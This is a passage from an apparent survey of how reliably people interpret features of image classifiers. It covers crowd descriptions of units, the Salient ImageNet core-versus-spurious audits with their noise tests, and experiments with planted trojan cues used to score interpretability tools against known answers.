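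Other differences would change an audit. Three people described a unit in ResNet-152 as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three descriptions may be true of the same 15 images. But the difference matters to an auditor studying how the model recognises snakes, because "brown snakes" suggests that the unit responds to the animal, while "long, thin objects" suggests that a garden hose might also activate it. The three people disagree about what else would activate the unit, and more images of the same kind would not settle that.

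In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) tried to use these descriptions as correct answers for testing automatic naming. They chose 103 ResNet-152 units for which at least two of the three descriptions were similar. Even for those units, labeling every unit "depictions" scored better on average than any naming method they compared. On two of their three similarity measures, "depictions" was closer to people's descriptions than the descriptions were to one another.

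They concluded that the descriptions are too noisy to serve as a standard. The result is also evidence against the measures, since a good measure of meaning should not give a high score to a word that is uninformative about the unit. Either way, an auditor should be wary of settling disagreements by choosing the description closest to all the others, because this can select the vaguest one.

People are not always consistent even when someone else supplies the names. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues showed online workers the ten images that most strongly activated a unit, together with four candidate names. The workers rated how well each name described most of the images, then picked the best one. In about 27 per cent of 3,000 responses, they picked a name that was not among those they had rated highest. Screening workers by track record did not prevent careless answers, since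 all of them had approval rates above 98 per cent and more than 10,000 accepted tasks. Bai and colleagues discarded the inconsistent responses, but an auditor who asked only for the best name could not have detected them.

### Feeling sure and being right

How sure people are of a name is separate from how much the name covers. To test for overconfidence, a researcher must have people state their confidence as a probability and then check their answers. If someone is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers they give with 80 per cent confidence are right.

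The three-point confidence ratings in the forced-choice experiments can show whether people are right more often when they are more confident. But they can't show whether people are overconfident overall, because nobody has defined how often a "very confident" answer should be right.

Even the more limited comparison requires data on the wrong answers. In the text of their 2020 paper, Borowski and colleagues compare confidence on correct trials only, and they plot the wrong answers separately. Suppose a participant gets 82 of 100 trials right and feels very confident on 41 of those. If the participant also feels very confident on 9 of the 18 wrong trials, very confident answers are right 82 per cent of the time, the same as all answers, so confidence doesn't help identify which answers are right. If confidence on the correct trials stays the same but the participant feels very confident on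 only 2 of the wrong trials, very confident answers are right 95 per cent of the time.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared people's confidence with their accuracy in 2023 and found confidence a useful guide mainly with photographs. But their participants were choosing between two images, and their confidence may differ from the confidence people have in a name.

There is less evidence on whether people's confidence matches their accuracy when they name features freely. People weren't asked how sure they were in either the AlexNet experiment or the collection of 60,000 descriptions. Colin and colleagues did ask in 2026, and found that people felt surest about the model they described least consistently, but agreement between descriptions is only a proxy for accuracy. Measuring calibration would require testing each name on new photographs and comparing the result with the confidence of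 the person who gave the name. This wasn't done in any of the three studies, so an auditor can't tell from them how much to discount a confident name.

### Do people see concepts that aren't there?

Freiesleben argues that confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits one's expectations, leads people to find human concepts in feature visualizations. The images look strange and ambiguous, so viewers can pick out whatever they recognise. A network may also rely on textures that people don't notice or have no word for. The argument is plausible, but Freiesleben does not support it with measurements.

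In the AlexNet study, viewers said they saw no common object about 79 per cent of the time in the hidden layers, so they did not find familiar things everywhere. They had good reason to be cautious, because their training included examples for which "no" was the right answer. The workers who described 20,000 units had to write a sentence about each one. Their instructions said the regions might show several different things, but a person under mild pressure to write a description may well find a pattern where someone who could answer "no" would not.

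An experiment could measure the bias by including panels that combine images from several unrelated units and counting how often people give them a single name. Each of the 3,299 panels in the AlexNet experiment showed a single real unit, so the "yes" answers in conv5 (21.7 per cent) may include false recognitions, and there is no way to tell how many.

A related worry is what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it in detail. Someone who sees a unit's top images and thinks "wire fence" may feel they understand the unit, and discover the gaps only when asked whether it would respond to a tennis racket.

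Borowski and colleagues collected ratings that bear on the illusion, though they were not testing for it. The 23 participants in their second experiment rated how intuitive the synthetic images of three units were, before and after many rounds of prediction with feedback. The ratings rose slightly on average, and the rise was significant for only one of the three units. If the illusion were strong here, one might expect the ratings to fall once people had tried to use the images. However, participants rated the images and not their own understanding, and they made their predictions about units other than the three they rated.

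Studies of other kinds of explanation give more reason for concern. Borowski and colleagues report that in a 2020 experiment by Hase and Bansal, which used text and tables, people's ratings of an explanation's helpfulness did not predict how well they performed with it. In another 2020 experiment, by Chu and colleagues, people used a model's help to estimate ages from photographs of faces, and faulty explanations did not reduce their trust. Both experiments tested explanations of a model's decisions, so they don't show how people judge the names of single units. But they suggest that it is risky for an auditor to accept a name because the person who gave it found the images helpful.

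## Sorting features into core and spurious: the ImageNet audits

An auditor looking for shortcuts may not need a feature's exact name, only whether it responds to the object itself. One person might call a feature "pond" and another "ripples", but both would agree that it doesn't respond to part of a duck. Singla and Feizi used this coarser distinction in their 2021 audit of ImageNet. They asked people whether each of the features that contributed most to a class showed the object or something else.

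### From 2,048 features to five

The features came from a robust ResNet-50, whose last layer before the output has 2,048 units. Singla and Feizi chose a robust model because its heatmaps tend to make more sense to people. Feature attacks also work better on it, because in a standard model the changes that raise a unit's activation are often too slight for a person to see.

Nobody could inspect 2,048 features for every class, so the researchers ranked them. For each class c, they took the training images that the robust model labelled c, calculated the average activation f̄_j(c) of each feature j, and multiplied it by the feature's weight for that class:

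I_cj = w_cj · f̄_j(c)

The result is the average amount that feature j adds to the model's score for class c. For each class, they kept the five features with the highest values. To limit the cost, they covered only 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because a standard or a robust ResNet-50 was especially accurate or inaccurate on them. This gave 1,160 class-feature pairs.

The top five features for each class leave out much of what the model uses. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, restricted a similar robust ResNet-50 to the ten features with the largest weights for each class, and its accuracy fell from 61 to 29 per cent. They ranked features by weight alone, so the figure doesn't apply exactly to Singla and Feizi's audit. Still, finding nothing spurious among a class's top five features doesn't show that the model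 uses no spurious features for that class. Singla and Feizi found at least 19 spurious features at each of the five ranks, with more at ranks four and five than at the first three, and they suggested that a thorough audit would include lower-ranked features.

### What the workers saw

Each task paired one feature with one class. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the five photographs that activated the feature most, out of those the robust model had assigned to the class. They also saw these photographs with heatmaps and after a feature attack. A second panel showed the class's name, a definition, Wikipedia links and three ordinary photographs of the object. The workers judged whether the red region of the heatmaps was on the main object, a separate object or the background, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and gave a reason.

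Five workers judged each pair. A pair counted as spurious if at least three of them chose "separate object" or "background", in any combination, and as core otherwise. In 2022, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi) extended the audit to the other 768 classes, with 137 workers giving 19,200 judgements.

| | First audit | Extended audit, including the first |
|---|---|---|
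| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Pairs of class and feature | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Judged spurious | 160 (13.8%) | 630 (12.6%) |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with all five features spurious | 3 | 15 |

The three classes with five spurious features each in the first audit were "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Each verdict applies to one feature for one class, so the same feature can be spurious for one class and core for another. Workers judged one feature, which seems to respond to mountains, spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano".

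Majority voting hides close decisions. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) reproduces all five workers' answers for one feature of "Alpine ibex". Two workers chose the main object, and one of them explained that the leg and head were in focus. Of the other three, two chose the background and one chose a separate object, and two of these three mentioned a mountain. The feature counts as spurious by three votes to two, although the workers disagreed about what the heatmaps highlighted. The total of 630 doesn't show how many verdicts were this close. To correct that total for mistakes, an auditor would first have to measure how often workers make them.

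### Does the feature highlight the same thing in other photographs?

The workers had judged each feature from five photographs, and Singla and Feizi wanted to apply those judgments to many more. For each feature, they took the 65 photographs in the class that activated it most, about 5 per cent of the class. In a new task, they showed workers the top five and bottom five of the 65, with heatmaps, and asked whether the focus was the same in both groups. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, or 95 per cent, most workers said it was.

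The extended audit used a harder check, which covered the top 260 photographs, or 20 per cent of the class. Workers compared three groups of five and had to point out any heatmap that looked different from most others in its group. Of the 630 spurious features, 547 passed (86.8 per cent), compared with 4,216 of the 4,370 core features (96.5 per cent). The pass mark is given as a majority of the five workers in the body of the paper, but as at least four in its appendix.

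Spurious features therefore failed nearly four times as often as core ones. One likely reason is that almost every photograph of a class contains the object, while the spurious cue appears in only some of them, perhaps fewer than 260. Spurious features also passed less often than in the first audit, which fits the forced-choice experiments, where people did worse as the photographs became less extreme. But the extended audit also had stricter questions and more classes, so the photographs may not explain the whole difference.

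The 95 per cent figure shows only that the heatmaps stay on what looks like the same thing, not that 95 per cent of the verdicts are right. If every heatmap covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it, workers will answer "same" whichever of the two activates the unit. A reading can therefore pass the check even if it is wrong in the same way for all 260 photographs.

### How far the experiments with people apply

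The audit avoided several of the problems that made people's judgements unreliable in controlled experiments. Workers saw photographs, which had helped people predict a unit's response to other photographs better than synthetic images did. They chose from three options instead of writing their own descriptions, so it didn't matter if one person would have written "pond" and another "ripples". All five top photographs came from one predicted class. An auditor will rarely see both cats and cars among images labelled "cougar", so a unit that responds to both may have a single clear meaning within that class.

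The robust model probably helped too, since synthetic images had been more informative about its units than about an ordinary ResNet-50's. For these reasons, it would be wrong to apply the controlled experiments' accuracies of 67 or 80 per cent to the audit's verdicts.

But keeping to one class also means that the object appears in nearly every photograph, so it is hard to tell whether a feature responds to the object or to something that appears with it. Heatmaps solve this when the two are in different places. In one set of landscape photographs, they showed that a feature was responding to the ground and not to the sky or water. They don't solve it when the two overlap, as when wires run across the animal. And in the experiment with covered photographs, showing people where to look did not make them more accurate.

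People in that experiment also seemed to favour the main object whatever the unit responded to. In the first audit, a worker who answered "main object" every time would have agreed with the majority on 1,000 of 1,160 pairs, or 86 per cent, so high agreement wouldn't show that workers can recognise a spurious feature. An auditor needs to know how often workers call a spurious feature spurious, which requires test features with known answers. For quality control, Singla and Feizi instead describe admitting only workers with good approval records and rejecting short or generic reasons.

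### Feature attacks in the hard cases

When a heatmap covered several things in a photograph, workers were supposed to use the feature attack. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) had introduced this use of the attack in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. For one feature, the heatmaps fell on a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third. The attack strengthened the limbs and tail, so they concluded that the feature responds to those. They also reported from a crowd study that their visualizations helped people understand features.

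A feature attack is still a synthetic image, which Singla and Feizi made by altering a photograph over 25 steps of optimization, with a limit on how far it could change. A worker can compare the result with the original photograph, which should make it easier to interpret than an ordinary feature visualization. But the attack matters most when the heatmap has failed, and in the covering experiment synthetic images were no better than photographs at showing people what drives a unit.

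The starting photograph also limits what an attack can reveal. Suppose a unit responds to wires only when there is an animal behind them. If the attack starts from a photograph of a cougar behind wires, the optimizer can raise the activation by strengthening the wires, and the picture will look the same as for a unit that responds to wires alone. An auditor could tell the two units apart by starting from a photograph of an empty enclosure, where the optimizer should have to add an animal to activate the first unit.

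Workers' written reasons suggest they seldom relied on the feature attacks. The questionnaire called the heatmaps "highlighted" and the attacks "amplified", and workers used "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified" 29 times. This is a rough measure, because the question contained the word "highlighted" and people can use a picture without mentioning it. But the instructions also told workers to ignore the attacks unless the red region covered more than one object, so the attacks probably decided few of the 160 verdicts. The cougar and wires examples show how the researchers interpreted a feature, and a typical worker may have interpreted it differently.

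The instructions may have influenced some answers more directly. They listed the wires in front of a cougar, tree branches around a bird and water behind an albatross as examples of things that are not part of the main object. One of the features that workers judged spurious is a background feature of the class "albatross". If it responds to water, the instructions had already given workers the answer.

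### The noise test

To measure how much a model relies on each feature, Singla and Feizi added noise in proportion to the feature's response at each point of the photograph:

x′ = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here x is the photograph, z is random noise, and m is a mask made from the feature's heatmap, with values from 0 where the feature doesn't respond to 1 where it responds most. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the strength of the noise. They used σ = 0.25, which left the pictures' content recognisable, and measured how much accuracy a standard ResNet-50 lost on the feature's 65 photographs.

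Without added noise, the model correctly labelled 95.4 per cent of the photographs in the class "drake", a male duck. Adding noise to the regions of any one of the three core features, which include the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points. Adding noise to the regions of either of the two spurious features, which include the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 points.

The spurious regions received more noise in total, so the comparison was not quite fair. Singla and Feizi corrected for this by strengthening the noise on the core regions until the overall change to the image was similar. The next table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the 15 classes they illustrate. For "drake", it gives the largest loss for a core feature and the smallest for a spurious one.

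| Class | Core region, original noise | Core region, matched noise | Spurious region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 4.6 | 16.9 | 41.5 |
| Ostrich | 0.0 | 6.2 | 20.0 |
| House finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |
| Coucal | 0.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| Jacamar | 0.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |

With the noise matched, the result for "drake" holds, but the core region now matters more for the last three classes. Singla and Feizi describe the trends as similar. In their figures, the spurious region still matters more in 11 of the 15 classes, less in three, and about equally in "bulbul", where the difference is a single photograph. Matching the noise changed the conclusion often enough that an auditor shouldn't rely on the unmatched figures.

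The test can still be informative when a feature's name is wrong. If the model loses 41.5 points when noise disturbs the area around a duck, it was using something there, whether the water, the ripples or a reflection. The auditor can report that the model depends on the surroundings without deciding which of these it uses. But misjudging the region would undermine that report. If the mask for "water" also covers the lower half of the bird, the noise damages the duck too, and some of the loss comes from a core feature.

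A model can also rely on the same spurious feature more for some classes than for others. Workers judged one feature, apparently water, spurious for at least five classes. Adding noise to its region lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 41.5 points for "drake" and 27.7 for "hippopotamus", but only 4.6 for "black swan" and 3.1 each for "American coot" and "red-breasted merganser". An auditor using only the workers' answers would report five shortcuts, though the model barely depends on three of them.

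### A second version with a different answer

Singla and Feizi also averaged over classes and found that four standard models lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. They concluded that the models don't distinguish between the two. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi later identified three problems with the comparison: the two averages came from different photographs and classes, the spurious masks were less reliable than the core ones, and a spurious mask could overlap the object.

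In their revised test, they combined the masks of a class's core features, expanded the combined mask to cover more of the object, and treated everything else as non-core. They then added noise to each region separately, using the same photographs for both. All 42 models lost more accuracy from noise on the core region. A standard ResNet-50 lost 34.6 points from noise on the core region and 7.7 from noise on the rest of the picture. On average, these models depended more on the object than on its surroundings, which contradicts the earlier conclusion. This doesn't rule out a strong shortcut in an individual class such as "drake".

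The revised test uses only the features that workers judged core, not the ones they judged spurious. It counts any part of the object that the core features miss as surroundings. It is therefore a better measure of how much a model uses the object, but an auditor can't use it to identify which of the things that appear with the object is the shortcut.

To compare models, the researchers also had to allow for the fact that some of them tolerate noise anywhere in the picture. Write a_C for accuracy with noise outside the core region, a_S for accuracy with noise on it, and ā for the average of the two. Their measure is

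RCS = (a_C − a_S) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a model with the same average accuracy. The measure is 1 if the gap is that large and 0 if noise does equal damage in both places. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, which the researchers took as a sign that transformers rely more on spurious features. They suggest that the heavy image augmentation used to train many transformers might contribute, but they did not test this.

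### Using one model's features to judge another

Workers looked only at features from the robust ResNet-50, and the researchers then tested other models on the regions those features marked. Singla, Nushi and colleagues had suggested treating features taken from one model to study another as attributes of the data. On this reading, a feature judged spurious is a pattern that accompanies a class in ImageNet, and each model must be tested separately to see whether it uses that pattern.

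The original form of the noise test produces quite different results for different models. The table shows accuracy losses, in percentage points, for four spurious features in the extended audit.

| Class | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loggerhead turtle | 73.8 | 35.4 | 53.8 | 30.8 |
| Three-toed sloth | 64.6 | 24.6 | 67.7 | 4.6 |
| Mountain tent | 47.7 | 10.8 | 75.4 | 20.0 |
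| Police van | 44.6 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 13.8 |

Some of this variation arises because the models differ in how well they tolerate noise. Noise tolerance can't explain all of it, since CLIP lost the most of the four models for "mountain tent" and the least for "police van". An auditor who wants to report a shortcut in a particular model has to test that model.

Wang and colleagues defend the use of a single model's features by arguing that models trained on the same data will learn much the same shortcuts, because the data determine which patterns predict a class. They measured how much accuracy each of 89 models lost in each class when the spurious cues were weak. The average correlation between two models' losses was 0.69, so one model's losses account for about half of the variation in another's. The losses of CLIP models used without further training on ImageNet correlated least with those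 of the other models.

This supports borrowing features when both models were trained on ImageNet, but it is weaker support for a model trained on other data. Because the robust model's ranking determined what workers saw, the audit can't find a shortcut that the robust model doesn't use, even if another model relies on it heavily. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they will have missed some shortcuts.

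### Comparing ordinary photographs instead of adding noise

Wang and colleagues object to the noise test because noisy patches don't look like anything a model meets in ordinary use, and because the results depend heavily on the strength of the noise. They replaced it with a comparison between real photographs. For each photograph x of a class, they calculated a "spuriosity" score from the n features that workers had judged spurious for that class:

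S(x) = (1 / n) · Σ_j (f_j(x) − μ_j) / σ_j

where μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of feature j's activation within the class. Otters in water score high, for example, and otters on land score low. The researchers then compared a model's accuracy on the ten highest-scoring and the ten lowest-scoring validation photographs of each class. All 89 models did worse on the low-scoring ones, by about 10 to 30 percentage points on average.

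In 15.7 per cent of the classes, the models were less accurate when the spurious cue was prominent. For "car wheel", accuracy was on average 54.2 points lower on photographs where the spurious cue, the body of the car, was prominent. ImageNet has several classes for cars, so a model may reasonably label such a picture as a car rather than a wheel. Nearly two thirds of the spurious features were core for some other class, so a spurious cue can push a model towards a different label as well as towards the right one.

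This method uses the same 630 verdicts, so it repeats any mistakes in them. Suppose workers wrongly judged a feature to be background when it responds to the otter's fur. The lowest-scoring photographs would then show otters that are small or half hidden. Models would do worse on these, and the auditor would mistake the drop for reliance on a shortcut. Even when the verdict is right, photographs without the usual background may be unusual in other ways, such as the animal's pose. Unlike an edit that changes one thing, ranking photographs can't rule out these differences as the cause.

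### Audits that choose or test features differently

Barlow, a method developed by Singla, Nushi and colleagues, searches for features of a robust model whose activation helps predict when the model under study will be wrong. For example, a standard ResNet-50 mislabelled about 31 per cent of the training photographs of purses. Among the photographs that only weakly activated a feature that seems to respond to buckles, the error rate was 42 per cent, and this group accounted for 64 per cent of the mistakes.

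Those error rates remain correct even if "buckle" is the wrong name. The name matters when someone acts on it, for instance by masking buckles in the training photographs, as the researchers suggest. A buckle is part of a purse, so the model is relying too much on one core feature rather than on a spurious one. Singla and Feizi point out that if a model labels every photograph correctly because of the background, there are no mistakes for Barlow to explain and the shortcut stays hidden.

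Wong and colleagues replaced the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 with one that used only 20 to 30 features per class, which reduced its accuracy from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent. Annotators saw six photographs that strongly activated a feature, three from each of two classes. They said whether the photographs shared a pattern, described it in their own words, and judged for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or of the surroundings.

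Using two classes helps separate things that often appear together. If a feature responds strongly to both ducks on water and canoes on water, it probably isn't detecting ducks. Singla and Feizi object that the photographs had no heatmaps and that pictures from two classes can still have several things in common. Two classes could rule out some explanations for a feature and still leave several others, so combining heatmaps with several classes would be better than using either alone.

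Wong and colleagues also tested whether adding the thing annotators had named to a photograph could change the model's label. The model with the reduced last layer labelled photographs of other things "ballplayer" when a chain-link fence was added and "snorkel" when water was added. The original model changed its label in only some of these cases. Unlike adding noise to a heatmap region, these edits test the annotators' words directly. But they are selected examples, so they don't show what proportion of the annotators' descriptions would pass this test.

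Another of their experiments tested whether people could recognise a feature visualization in a photograph. More than 30 per cent of the reduced model's mistakes could each be corrected by setting a single feature to zero. Annotators saw a visualization of that feature next to the mislabelled photograph, without knowing the correct label or the model's. They said the two matched in 70.7 per cent of cases, compared with 16.6 per cent for a randomly chosen feature. Feature visualizations can therefore help people see what caused a model's mistake, at least when the alternative is an unrelated feature. Telling the responsible pattern from one that usually appears beside it would be harder.

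Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set a more demanding test for a spurious feature by checking whether it could make a classifier predict the class without the object present. They first searched ImageNet using combinations of a network's activations, which they call neural PCA components, and looked at visualizations of these components. They collected images that passed this test into Spurious ImageNet, a dataset that others can use to test any ImageNet classifier.

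For the duck, this would mean showing the model an empty pond. If the model predicts "drake", that is an error regardless of how workers read the heatmap or what they called the feature. Passing the test is less informative, because a model that never labels an empty pond "drake" may still need the water to recognise a partly hidden duck.

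## Tests in which the shortcut was planted and the right answer is known

Workers in the ImageNet audits judged 630 features spurious, but nobody knows how many of those judgments are wrong, because an ordinary model doesn't come with a list of the cues it learned. Researchers can compare a name with other people's names or with more photographs, but not with the right answer. They can avoid this problem by training a model to use a cue they chose. For example, if they train a model to label pictures containing a fork as "cicada", and people who study images made from the model say the cue is a hammer, the researchers know that answer is wrong.

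First, though, they have to check that the model learned the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, took pictures that a model did not assign to class j, added the cue c, and measured how often the model then switched to j:

score(c, j) = P[ model(x with c) = j | model(x) ≠ j ]

A model counted as relying on the cue only if this score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. Models don't always learn what researchers plant. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired each of five kinds of sound with a misleading background sound. The classifiers appeared to learn four of the pairings, but there was no evidence that they had learned to link dogs with clocks, so it would be unfair to count it as a mistake when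 people miss that pairing.

### Recognizing twelve planted cues

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve cues, which they call trojans, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that caused the model to label an image "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were everyday objects in ordinary photographs, such as a fork that caused the label "cicada".

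The researchers then used nine feature synthesis tools, which produce images that push a model towards a chosen output. Four of the tools were versions of feature visualization, and most of the others searched for patches that fool the model when pasted into a photograph. For each cue, participants saw ten images from one tool and chose which of eight options the images most resembled. The options were pictures for patch and style cues and words for object cues. The wrong options were similar to the right one in colour or meaning. Each tool had its own group of 100 people, and a tenth group saw the output of all nine. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

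The best single tool helped people choose correctly 49 per cent of the time, according to *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a report on a follow-up contest. If people recognize a cue with probability k and otherwise pick at random from the eight options, their expected score is k + (1 − k)/8, so a score of 49 per cent means that they recognized about 42 per cent of the cues. The true share may be lower, because the researchers suspect that some images that looked like random noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others, so people could choose correctly without recognizing anything.

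The tools differed widely:

| What people saw | How well they recognized the cues |
|---|---|
| Images from all nine tools | Best on average, but not significantly better than the best single tool |
| Patches made with an image generator (two tools) | Among the best single tools |
| Natural images chosen for their similarity to such patches (a tool called SNAFUE) | Among the best single tools |
| Feature visualizations of the output unit, drawn by a small network | Among the best single tools |
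| Standard feature visualizations, of either inner units or the output unit | Among the worst, with no compelling sign of success |

None of the tools worked for the style cues.

Visualizations of inner units were less useful than visualizations of the output unit, even though the researchers had chosen the inner units carefully. They doubled the activation of each unit in the last layer before the output and kept the ten that raised the relevant class's score most. They suggest that a network usually recognizes a cue through a pattern across many units, and that looking at several units separately introduces distractions. The workers in the ImageNet audits judged units picked in a similar way, but they also had photographs and a robust model to help them, so they may have done better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that visualizations of the units contributing most to a class will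 show its shortcut clearly.

The experiment doesn't show whether natural exemplars would have worked better than synthetic images, because none of the tools showed the photographs that most activated the output unit. That method could not have worked for the patch cues with an ordinary dataset, whose photographs don't contain the planted patch. The closest tool was SNAFUE, which searched about 265,000 natural images for ones that the network represented much like the synthetic patches. When the researchers added the four planted patches to that collection, SNAFUE put the right one in its top ten in only two of the four cases.

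Casper and colleagues also tested 16 heatmap methods on pictures that already contained a planted patch. Most were not reliably better at locating the patch than an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. The only one that consistently did better covers parts of the picture and measures the effect on the output. These heatmaps explain a model's whole decision, while those in the ImageNet audits show where a single unit responds.

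### Naming a cue without a list

The 2024 competition asked for images or captions that would help crowd workers do better than 49 per cent on the same twelve cues. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of the generated patches. By then several methods had helped people recognize the patch and object cues, but the style cues were still hard to recognize.

Entrants also tried to name four secret object cues in the same network, using any method. They had no list of options, so this was closer to an auditor's task. Five entries contained 20 guesses in total, and 15 were right.

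| Secret cue | Class it led to | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 5 of 5 | None |
| Carrot | Drum | 3 of 5 | Barrel, basket |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 4 of 5 | White dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 3 of 5 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

Some of the wrong guesses fit the class better than they fit the cue. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. The output unit for "drum" still responds to real drums, so an image that excites it may show features of real drums instead of the carrot. Tagade and Rumbelow, who made one of the entries, found that in images optimized for the highest output, strong natural features tended to obscure subtle ones such as planted cues. An auditor looking at images for the "drake" output unit could similarly miss the water if the duck's head excites the unit more.

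Even when the right answer is known, someone has to decide how close a name must be to count as correct. The organizers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" but rejected "Christmas tree" for a potted plant.

The 75 per cent success rate is not an estimate of how well ordinary annotators would do, because the entrants were researchers who used their own tools and knew that each cue was a natural object. The two entries that named all four cues also compared the altered model with an ordinary ImageNet model, and an auditor seldom has a copy of the model without the shortcut.

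### Finding a cue that nobody mentioned

Auditors may not know that there is a shortcut to find. Adebayo and colleagues studied this situation with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues.

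The three explanations were SmoothGrad, a kind of heatmap; TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on concepts a person chose in advance; and a ranking of training images by their influence on a prediction. None of them was a feature visualization. For comparison, some participants saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: shortcut model | Warned: normal model | Warned: shortcut model |
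|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who had no warning never clearly rejected the shortcut model, whichever explanation they saw. Those who had a warning clearly rejected it only when they saw TCAV. Heatmaps and TCAV helped the unwarned group somewhat, lowering its median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3. But a rating of 3 is neutral and doesn't show that anyone had identified the cue.

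Ratings like these may also understate what people noticed. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that pilot participants called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking people to name the cue would have been a more direct test.

Heatmaps also highlighted planted shortcuts that the model did not use. Adebayo and colleagues added a visible tag to pictures and scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the dog classifiers, the average scores of four heatmap methods ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 when the model relied on the tag, and from 0.73 to 0.81 when it did not. An annotator who saw the tag highlighted could hardly tell from the heatmap whether the model was using it.

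*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was less pessimistic. It proposed a different way to compare explanations when the cue is unknown, and argued that some may be effective.

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) included a form of feature visualization in a related test without human participants. They used "caricatures", synthetic images that show what a layer responds to in a given photograph. A program measured whether the caricatures of an altered ResNet-50 differed more from those of 12 normal networks than the normal ones differed from one another. It flagged all six models with a hidden trigger, but only one of four trained on photographs with the class number printed in a corner. Viewers therefore could not rely on the caricatures looking unusual, though they might still notice a digit that hardly affects the overall similarity of two images.

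### Highlighted examples and overlapping cues

Sixt and colleagues gave some people example images with highlighted regions, much like those the annotators in the ImageNet audits used. The images showed two kinds of invented animal made of blocks. The position of the legs defined the kind, but colour and block shape also tended to go with it. The researchers changed one attribute at a time to measure its effect on the model. They asked people whether each of five attributes was relevant, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192.

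| What people saw | All attributes correct | Colour correct | Background correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain images sorted by the model's output | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Images altered to change the model's output | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Example images with highlighted regions | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The first column is the average over the five attributes. People did not do significantly better overall with the altered images than with the plain ones, though the altered images helped them notice colour. People who saw highlighted examples did worse than chance, and about four in five wrongly thought the background mattered. The highlights often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't separate its colour from its shape. The highlighted patterns were also only weakly related to the model's output, which partly explains the poor results.

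Some people assumed that a relevant attribute had to fit every image, and most of them missed the colour cue. One wrote that colour could not matter because both kinds of animal came in blue. But a cue can influence a model even if it only makes one label more likely.

Poor explanations can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with people, including one with a deliberately biased classifier of huskies and wolves, and reports that uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

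### Testing hypotheses about a model's mistakes

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, found a way to score people's descriptions without planting anything. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs on which an object detector, a ResNet-18, often failed. Each student described 12 groups, in the form of a hypothesis such as "the model misses broccoli on pizza". The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted the description and calculated

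gap = accuracy on the object in general − accuracy on photographs that fit the description

A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was at least 20 percentage points. Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching photographs to test, and 51 per cent of those were correct. The figure was 73 per cent for groups made by the algorithm Domino, 49 per cent for those made by PlaneSpot, another algorithm, and 35 per cent for random selections of errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

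Hypotheses that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. For the two algorithms, 61 per cent of all hypotheses were correct, compared with 60 per cent of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs. The way the algorithms select photographs helps explain this. Suppose a model misses ten trains in snow but finds 990 others in snow. A group of the ten failures would strongly suggest that snow is the problem, although the model is right on 99 per cent of the snowy photographs. The top 60 images of the "Monarch butterfly" unit mislead people in a similar way.

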